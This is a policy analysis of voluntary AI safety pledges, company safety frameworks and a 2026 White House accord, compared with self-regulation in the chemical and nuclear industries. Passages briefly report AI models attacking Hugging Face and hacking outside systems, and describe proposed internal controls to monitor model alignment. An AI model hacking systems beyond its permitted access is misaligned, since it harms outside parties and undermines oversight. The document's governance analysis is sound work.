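Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Leaks and press reports didn't count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

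The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple, which signed only five months before the cutoff, scored 13 percent. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to what the White House wanted.

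The companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17 percent and 11 companies at zero. (One chart in the paper implies 23 percent, because it gives Palantir full marks where the text gives it none.)

One of the three indicators for weight security, for example, covered the companies' promise of a "robust insider threat detection program" to catch employees who might steal or leak a model. A company earned the point if it had published evidence of such a program for its models or AI services. Anthropic earned it because its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, mentioned an insider risk program. OpenAI did not earn it. Amazon did not either, because the researchers found no evidence specific to its Nova models.

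A zero therefore means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with an excellent secret program would score the same as a company with none. Companies have good reason to keep quiet about how they catch spies, and only the sixth commitment was a promise to publish anything. Scores can also be too high. Anthropic got its point for a statement in a policy document, which doesn't show that the program works.

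Companies that made no audio or images automatically got full marks for labeling them, which helped raise the average score on that commitment to 92 percent. Without its four automatic points, Anthropic's overall score would fall from 80 percent to 77 percent.

The study measures how much compliance the public could confirm, and actual compliance may have been much higher. Seventeen months after the first companies signed, outsiders could confirm only about half of what the 16 companies had promised. This is still a serious criticism, because one stated purpose of the commitments was to earn public trust.

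Asking the companies directly didn't settle much either. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, asked signatories to account for their progress. Google answered commitment by commitment. On securing model weights, it described its general security framework and an industry coalition it had helped start, but mentioned no program for detecting insider threats.

### Seoul and its deadline

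The Seoul promises were more precise. According to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below the thresholds. Companies could change their approach if they publicly explained why.

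Each company chose its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". The governments did not appoint anyone to check the results. Companies had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders would help judge their frameworks.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks well before the deadline. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last week or so, and xAI had only a draft. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, found that ten of the original 16 signatories had failed to keep at least part of the promise, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. It gave six companies an F and Anthropic the highest grade, a B-.

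By then the number of signatories had grown to 20, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found 12 published frameworks and named six companies that had promised one but not delivered it: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and OpenAI was second with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20 percent and xAI 16, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8. The median was 18 percent. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but a company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

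The frameworks were weakest on the most specific Seoul promises. The signatories had agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, but every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, because most used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Many also wrote that they "may consider" important steps, such as pausing development, instead of promising to take them.

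These ratings depend heavily on what the raters count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework was more explicit. AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that SaferAI ranked third. A high score for a framework shows that a company has promised a lot but doesn't show how well it keeps those promises.

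### Late and missing safety reports

On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a report on its safety testing. It published a short report about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organized by PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had labeled the March release experimental and said it was keeping its promises.

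Both sides had a case. In 2023 Google had promised to publish a report for every significant new public release, and in 2024 it had promised to be open about how it applied its framework. Millions of people could use an "experimental" model, so a report published weeks later did little to help anyone judge the risk beforehand. But neither promise included a deadline for the reports. The EU code later set one for its signatories.

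xAI's record was worse. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July it released Grok 4, whose hacking ability exceeded those thresholds, and published no model card, although it had promised to share its test results. In August it issued a final framework without the thresholds. The final version also dropped a commitment to have outside experts test xAI's safeguards. The company had agreed in Seoul to explain such changes publicly, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification.

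### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI (2023) introduced its Preparedness Framework as a "living document" and said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025 it revised the framework and, as Fortune (2025) reported, said it would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* gave a slightly different account, in which OpenAI might cautiously relax its safeguards if a rival released a "high-risk" system without comparable protections.

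If several companies adopt this kind of exception, the least careful developer effectively sets the standard for all of them. The exception is easy to defend in a single case, because holding back a second dangerous model may do little good when one is already on the market.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. Its first framework had set a threshold for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. The company said persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society would have to deal with much of this problem but thought OpenAI still had its own responsibility. The new version also left out an earlier plan for a team to look for kinds of risk not yet identified.

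In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for reducing the risks it still tracked, and did not present the revision as a retreat. Some safety experts praised the company for publishing the document at all.

OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had found that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the critical threshold for hacking, and another of its models had just attacked Hugging Face. Those events are good reasons to tighten the rules, but OpenAI was revising its limits when one of its models might have reached them, and nobody outside the company could veto the result.

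### Anthropic's pause

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a model reached a given level of ability, the company had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If the safeguards weren't ready, the policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

The early changes were small. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were less reliable. In May 2025 it narrowed the list of thieves its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, along with anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor, but made it in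 the same month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into use, and its promise to the White House had included protection against insiders.

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Of the recommendations it says, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations:

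- it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model;
- it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk of catastrophe, and its own precautions are weaker.

Neither applies in a close race against one careless rival, which is when a pause would cost Anthropic the most.

Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. An executive told TIME, in remarks Semafor quoted, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

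Anthropic had also found that its thresholds were hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high, and by the time slower laboratory studies had finished, more powerful models were available. A law with similar thresholds would face the same difficulty.

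In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many close observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and that some of them decided no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. Anthropic did explain itself at length, as the Seoul commitments required. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with the unexplained changes at other companies.

The new policy is less clearly consistent with the rest of the Seoul promise. Anthropic had agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. Under the new policy, the company might continue even if the risk from AI systems like its own is high, partly because its rivals' models are already dangerous. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets companies consider other risk factors when they set thresholds, but a threshold that rises whenever competitors are careless would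 do little to limit any company.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to disclose more. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and must sometimes submit it to outside reviewers. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its board, the power to approve those reviewers. It also said that it could still choose to pause.

### The case for pledges

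Companies can make pledges quickly. The White House got its first promises three months before Biden signed his executive order and more than two years before S.B. 53 took effect. But a pledge is only useful if it changes what a company does, and Wang and colleagues could not tell which practices the companies would have adopted anyway.

The best evidence that a pledge changed behavior comes from Anthropic's assessment of its own policy. To meet its ASL-3 standard, the company built filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it says some other companies have since added similar filters. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted comparable frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. The filters required work that a company interested only in appearances could have avoided. But Anthropic also says it could afford them, and it abandoned its pause commitment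 before the more expensive levels applied.

Supporters also value flexibility, because nobody in 2023 knew how to test for these dangers and a detailed law might have required the wrong tests. Anthropic plausibly used that flexibility well when it lengthened its testing interval. But xAI used it to remove the thresholds that its newest model had exceeded. Since the companies decide when to change their pledges, outsiders often can't tell whether a company changed one because it learned something or because the promise was inconvenient.

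A stronger argument is that pledges are a trial run for legislation. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for S.B. 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Once the leading developers had been publishing frameworks for a year or two, they could hardly tell legislators that publishing them was impossible. But S.B. 53 kept the frameworks' main weakness, which is that companies set their own limits.

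In 2023 Ee and O'Brien wondered whether the commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". They were a building block in California, but the outcome in Washington is less encouraging. Three years later Congress still had not passed a frontier AI law, and the companies had signed another voluntary accord.

As Wang and colleagues note, the pledges survived Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order. Eight days after the revocation, Schrantz (2025), replying to the Brennan Center on Amazon's behalf, wrote that the company was still investing in safety "in line with those commitments". But the new administration had little reason to cancel promises that placed no burden on it and that no official was enforcing. The companies could keep their names on the list while doing as much or as little as they liked.

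Since California's S.B. 53 took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic have each kept a voluntary framework alongside a separate document for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published its document for regulators in May 2026 to show how it meets the California law and the EU code. The company says its Preparedness Framework still covers "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". Stelling and colleagues think it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under S.B. 53. If courts look only at the document written for regulators, companies will remain free to drop any promise that goes further than the law.

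## Self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear industries

The pledges that AI companies made in 2023 and 2024 are too recent to show how voluntary codes work over decades. The American chemical and nuclear power industries have longer records with such codes, which each adopted after a disaster. Membership in the chemical industry's program did not reduce pollution and may have increased it, though it probably prevented some accidents. Nuclear plants became much safer under their code, but they also had a federal regulator that could shut them down.

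### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a voluntary safety program called Responsible Care the next year. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, adopted it in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

The American chemical companies wanted to repair their reputation. The share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990 (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*). Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careless company's accident could hurt careful ones too. The industry also expected stricter laws, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna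 and Delgado, 2013).

Members had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified procedures but not results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying by how much, so a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled anyone by the time King and Lenox wrote.

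Many economists expected such a program to fail because companies could join to improve their reputation and skip the expensive work. Other scholars thought companies would learn from one another, and that executives whose plants lagged would be embarrassed in front of their peers. King and Lenox tested both predictions with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. About a third of the plants belonged to members each year, and the rest served as the comparison group.

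King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because a pound of arsenic is more dangerous than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that figure.

The companies that joined were already dirtier than the others, and after 1990 they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, however, membership no longer had a statistically significant effect. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Members shared in that decline, but they improved no faster under the program than before it.

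Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to account for the fact that companies choose whether to join the program. If companies that find pollution hard to reduce are more likely to join, the program will look less effective than it is. The researchers therefore looked for factors that affect a company's decision to join but not the emissions of the plant being studied. Their working paper gives the example of Dow Chemical, where local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might lead the whole company to join without directly changing what a plant in Louisiana emits.

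By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the program. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of progress. The estimate assumes that a solution found in New Jersey doesn't make cleanup cheaper in Louisiana, which may not always be true. But neither study found evidence that membership reduced pollution.

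King and Lenox suggest that a safety program might make things worse because membership makes poor performers look like everyone else. This "smoke screen" may have helped them with activists and in court, leaving them under less pressure to clean up.

The program did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69.3 percent, or about three a year for every 100 plants. A second method, matching members' plants with similar ones outside the program, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

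The difference between pollution and accidents probably depends on who is harmed. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbors. Shared advice on preventing explosions therefore helps a company do something it already wants to do.

### What outside certification changed

In 2002 the association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. The requirement began in 2005, and companies had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. Andrew King wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that, according to a federal report, his study with Lenox had a direct role in improving the program.

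Another reason for the association to change was that its members could no longer claim to be doing much more than the law required. By 2002, government rules covered 75 percent of Responsible Care's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988. The program hadn't prevented regulation, though nobody can tell whether stricter rules would have come sooner without it.

Auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting goals and measuring progress, but did not limit its emissions. In preliminary results, Vidovic and colleagues found that members' emissions fell after certification compared with those of other chemical plants, but members still polluted more than the others, and their emissions did not begin to fall faster. Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and found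 that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. If members had already prevented the accidents that were easiest to prevent before 2005, the auditors may have had little left to improve.

Certification was a smaller change than it might seem, because an auditor who checks only a company's procedures can approve a plant that follows them carefully and still pollutes heavily.

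### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted strict federal standards, but it also told the industry to set and police standards of its own. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

The main study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), for which he conducted well over a hundred interviews. It describes safety practices before the Three Mile Island accident as appalling. The utilities had largely ignored one another, but after the accident they realized that an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, which made each company a hostage to the worst operator. Rees considered the self-regulation that followed a surprising success.

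The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described the institute in 2011, while considering whether oil companies should have something similar. The United States then had 104 reactors at 66 sites, run by 26 utilities. About 20 inspectors visited each site every two years. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection alone. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two more on site, where they also watched operators handle simulated emergencies.

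Each plant received a grade from 1 (best) to 5. At an annual conference, the institute's president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others there. A plant graded 5 had to shut down, but none had received that grade since the late 1980s. One chief executive said the process got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

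Poor grades also make insurance more expensive. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants. Its staff can look at the grades, and it charges lower premiums for the best plants. No utility had ever left the institute. One that did would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equally strict oversight, and would risk losing its coverage.

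The institute's power became clear at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Starting in December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems there, including workers asleep on the job, and found the company's response inadequate. Their concerns led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, to order the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a restart plan, a panel the institute had convened criticized it so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

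Peach Bottom also makes it hard to credit the institute alone. The institute's inspectors found the problems and its panel helped remove the executives, but the NRC closed the plant. The institute normally keeps its grades from the public and the NRC, but it tells the NRC about serious problems. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", because utilities knew it could act if they ignored their peers.

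Automatic emergency shutdowns at nuclear plants became much rarer, and the plants ran more efficiently. But every utility belonged to the institute, so researchers could not compare members with non-members, which they had been able to do with chemical companies. The NRC also reviewed its own safety rules after Three Mile Island, which may account for part of the improvement. A 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cited by Camacho (2026) in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, may be the best attempt to separate these effects. The researchers modeled the institute's effect and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

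Utilities had a financial reason to want this, just as chemical companies had a reason to avoid explosions. Jeff Place, an executive at the institute, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. But safety and profit don't always coincide, and peer inspection doesn't catch everything. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reviewed near-misses at American plants in 2010 and found that many had happened because owners, and often the NRC, tolerated known problems. The Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, for example, had stopped routinely replacing certain safety parts before it had another way to monitor their wear. An old part failed and disabled critical safety equipment. The group has also questioned whether inspectors can be impartial when the industry pays them.

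The arrangement was under strain in 2026. New companies, many of them founded by technology entrepreneurs, were designing small reactors, and some saw the institute as more red tape. Only one of the nine companies in an Energy Department pilot program for advanced reactors had joined the institute's program for suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, another of the nine, said it was too early to commit because it was not yet clear how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

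At the same time, the NRC planned to reduce its inspections. Its chair, Ho Nieh, justified this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and said the institute's reviews were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That may be true, but if utilities cooperate with the institute partly because they fear the NRC, a weaker NRC could also weaken the institute.

### Why companies volunteer, and when the public gains

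Both industries adopted their codes when they had reason to expect stricter laws. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, built an economic model of this situation. Companies first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether a law would improve on this enough to be worth the time and money of campaigning for it. If they campaign, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard. Companies that foresee this may do just enough voluntarily that citizens decide not to campaign.

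The model predicts that companies will regulate themselves more when citizens can organize more easily. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in data on toxic emissions, which fell more where conservation groups had more members.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a law would cost a company 100 and has a 50 percent chance of passing. The company's expected cost is then 50. A voluntary pledge would cost 15 and reduce the chance of a law to 20 percent. Making the pledge would lower the company's expected cost to 35 (15 plus 20), so it should do so. But if the law had only a 10 percent chance of passing without a pledge, the company's expected cost would be 10. Even a pledge that removed the threat completely would cost 15, so the company would not make one.

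A pledge that benefits the company can still leave the public worse off. Suppose the law would provide 100 units of protection and the pledge 30. Without the pledge, the public can expect 50 units. With it, the public has a 20 percent chance of getting 100 units from the law and an 80 percent chance of getting only 30 from the pledge, so it can expect 44 units (20 plus 24).

If the pledge provides 50 units instead of 30 and the other figures stay the same, expected protection rises to 60 and the public gains. With these figures, a pledge helps the public only if it provides more than 37.5 units, a little over a third of what the law would provide.

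Pledges are most useful to the public when a law is unlikely. If the law has a 10 percent chance of passing, the public can expect 10 units of protection without a pledge and at least 30 with even the weaker pledge. Unfortunately, the company has no reason to make a pledge when a law is that unlikely.

The example assumes that the company keeps its pledge once the threat of a law is gone. If it drops the pledge, the public's expected protection falls from 44 to 20. On the other hand, the example leaves out the cost of campaigning. Maxwell and colleagues showed that under some conditions everyone gains from a voluntary measure, because citizens avoid the expense of a political fight.

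Self-regulation of coal ash, the toxic waste from coal-fired power plants, may have harmed the public. Electric utilities that had opposed regulation adopted a voluntary plan for managing the ash, and the Environmental Protection Agency backed away from writing rules. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee collapsed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. But political opposition had already delayed regulation, so the voluntary plan may not be why the agency backed away.

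### Which conditions hold for AI developers

The table compares the two older industries with developers of frontier AI models.

| Condition | Chemicals, before 2005 | Nuclear power | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies, nearly all taking part | No: at most 160 members among some 1,500 companies | Yes: 26 utilities in 2011, all members | Partly: few leading developers, but some refuse to join |
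| Little competition between members | No | Yes: government regulation limited it | No |
| Expert inspection from outside the company | No: members assessed themselves | Yes: every two years | Partly: mostly voluntary |
| A real cost for failing | No: no expulsions | Yes: higher premiums and pressure from peers | Varies by place and company |
| A regulator that can act on failures | Not on breaches of the code | Yes | In the EU, but only to a limited extent in the United States |
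| The company bears much of the harm | For accidents, but not for most pollution | To a large extent | Partly |

In both older industries, companies shared a reputation, so it is not in the table. It gave them a reason to start a program, but not necessarily to make it work. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members by changing what the public thinks instead of what the members do. AI companies have the same choice after an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face.

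Competition is probably the biggest difference between AI developers and nuclear utilities. A utility did not lose customers by helping another fix its training program, but an AI developer that explains how it solved a problem may help a rival catch up. It could also lose its lead if safety tests caused a long delay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes AI developers as in an "existential" race for market share, which leads them to invest too little in safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety policies with exceptions for competitors' behavior, whereas a nuclear utility could hardly have argued that it should run a reactor less safely because another utility did.

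The oil spill commission also warned that copying the institute could be difficult because companies with different technologies might not want rivals' employees inspecting their facilities and learning their secrets. AI developers could use independent specialists instead, but those specialists would need to know as much as the people they were inspecting. The nuclear institute got that expertise by matching industry salaries, which would be expensive in AI. Its inspectors also had only a few familiar reactor designs to learn. AI models change every few months, and experts still disagree about which tests show that a model is safe.

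Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more hopeful in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. They studied aviation as well as nuclear power and concluded that industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading AI developers set up, could serve an important function. The small number of leading developers supports this view, because peer pressure works better among a few executives who know one another than among 1,500 companies.

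Insurance might replace some of the missing pressure. Trout proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialized insurer that they own together, as the utilities do. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and so has an interest in the idea. Trout also concedes that such an insurer is unlikely to appear unless the government requires coverage. Existing insurers may be becoming less willing to cover AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes that outside experts audit frontier AI, cites a Financial Times report that insurers were retreating from AI cover because they feared multibillion-dollar claims.

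AI companies also bear only part of the harm that their models could cause. A developer has commercial reasons to stop a model from making mistakes that annoy customers, much as a utility has reasons to prevent shutdowns. It has less reason to spend heavily on protecting strangers from an escaped agent or a biological weapon, unless courts or regulators make it pay. The chemical industry's record suggests that a voluntary code will do more to prevent mistakes that annoy customers than to protect strangers.

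A regulator could change those incentives. The EU's code of practice comes closest to the nuclear arrangement because the AI Office can enforce the law behind it. California's fines are probably too small to have the same effect. The outside audits that leading developers promised in September 2026 could work somewhat like the nuclear institute's inspections. Whether they change what companies do will depend on what the auditors measure, who sees the results and what happens to a developer that fails.

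## The White House accord of September 2026

Six leading developers signed a safety accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026, promising outside audits. The accord has no penalties, and Trump opposes the kind of federal law that could add them. Over the summer, however, his administration had influenced when the public could use some of the most capable American models. The companies therefore had more reason to cooperate than in 2023, when the Biden administration asked them for voluntary promises.

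### Control over releases without a licensing law

The hacking ability of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, alarmed officials. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order giving his officials 60 days to write a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, under which developers would submit models to the government up to 30 days before release. Trump had refused to sign an earlier draft that allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on LessWrong. The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as Forlini (2026) noted in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed without an order to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, evaluate their models before release, according to Giga.law's *Google,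 Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

On June 12 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and on Fable 5, the version for the general public. Officials feared that foreign adversaries would use Fable to attack American companies and infrastructure, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) called the result a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using the model. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, presumably because it couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones. It restored them on July 1, after working with the government on security.

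OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it instead started with a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that the government had vetted these partners. Sam Altman called the change "bad news". OpenAI released the model to everyone on July 9, a day after Axios reported that the administration had approved the general release.

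Conner (2026) calls this a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare. Conner, who works at a progressive think tank, makes the argument at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. A licensing authority sets standards, decides who gets early access and says when a product may go on sale, and the administration had done all three informally. Conner concedes that no single step amounted to licensing. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a rival's models off the market, so it had good reason to treat a request as an order.

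The timing supports Conner's reading, though it doesn't prove that officials threatened OpenAI. "Licensing" is too generous a word in one respect, because license applicants can usually read the criteria and appeal a refusal. The White House has not published its framework, so outsiders can't tell whether developers can appeal.

Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same, but objects to how much discretion officials have. They could secretly give one political party early access to a model, or delay a company while approving a rival in which the president's family had invested. Conner doesn't claim that either has happened. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon contract, which makes it harder to trust officials with that discretion.

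Companies reviewed a draft of the framework at the White House on August 4, and the administration then declined to publish it. According to Conner, the public still doesn't know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose testing institute depends on companies giving it early access. In a post on X quoted by Forlini, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Smaller AI developers were also unhappy, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

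Legal critics had found opposite faults in the June order within a week of its signing. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it contained most of what a workable system would need but should have been mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it relied on broad presidential discretion and avoided ordinary rulemaking. Another executive order making the reviews mandatory would satisfy Olaizola Rosenblat but add to Heath's concerns. A statute with published criteria and a right to go to court could satisfy both.

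### Four points and six signatures

The White House called the accord the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but Trump published it on Truth Social as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The second title is misleading because Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The accord covers today's frontier models and is unrelated to the ban on superintelligence that campaigners want.

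The text takes up one page, with the signatures on another. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the model from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
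2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. The accord states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

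Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which is best known for making the chips the others use. Microsoft and Amazon, which both made the 2023 pledges, did not sign.

The last three points check the first, and none of the four sets a level of risk at which a company must hold a model back. The 2024 Seoul commitments at least tried to do that. Under the accord, an auditor could truthfully report that a company's controls work as designed even if the design is too weak.

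Executives can ignore their own safety staff, and the accord does address this problem. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the fourth point, such warnings should also reach independent directors. That would help only if the directors were willing to delay a product against the chief executive's wishes.

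Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Courts enforce constitutions, but neither the White House nor the companies announced any way to enforce the accord. Trump also said it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into models because they are so complex, but the accord relies on outside auditors.

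He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that this list left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers. That agency would be a natural choice to act against a company that advertised an audit it had not commissioned.

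State law may give some of the promises legal force anyway. A large developer that wrote the accord's audits into its S.B. 53 framework would have to carry them out or face a fine. But developers could choose not to include the audits, or could remove them later.

### The deadlines agreed on December 3

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the six companies met the administration's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed to some. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The White House's list has SpaceX in place of xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out the dates:

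| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

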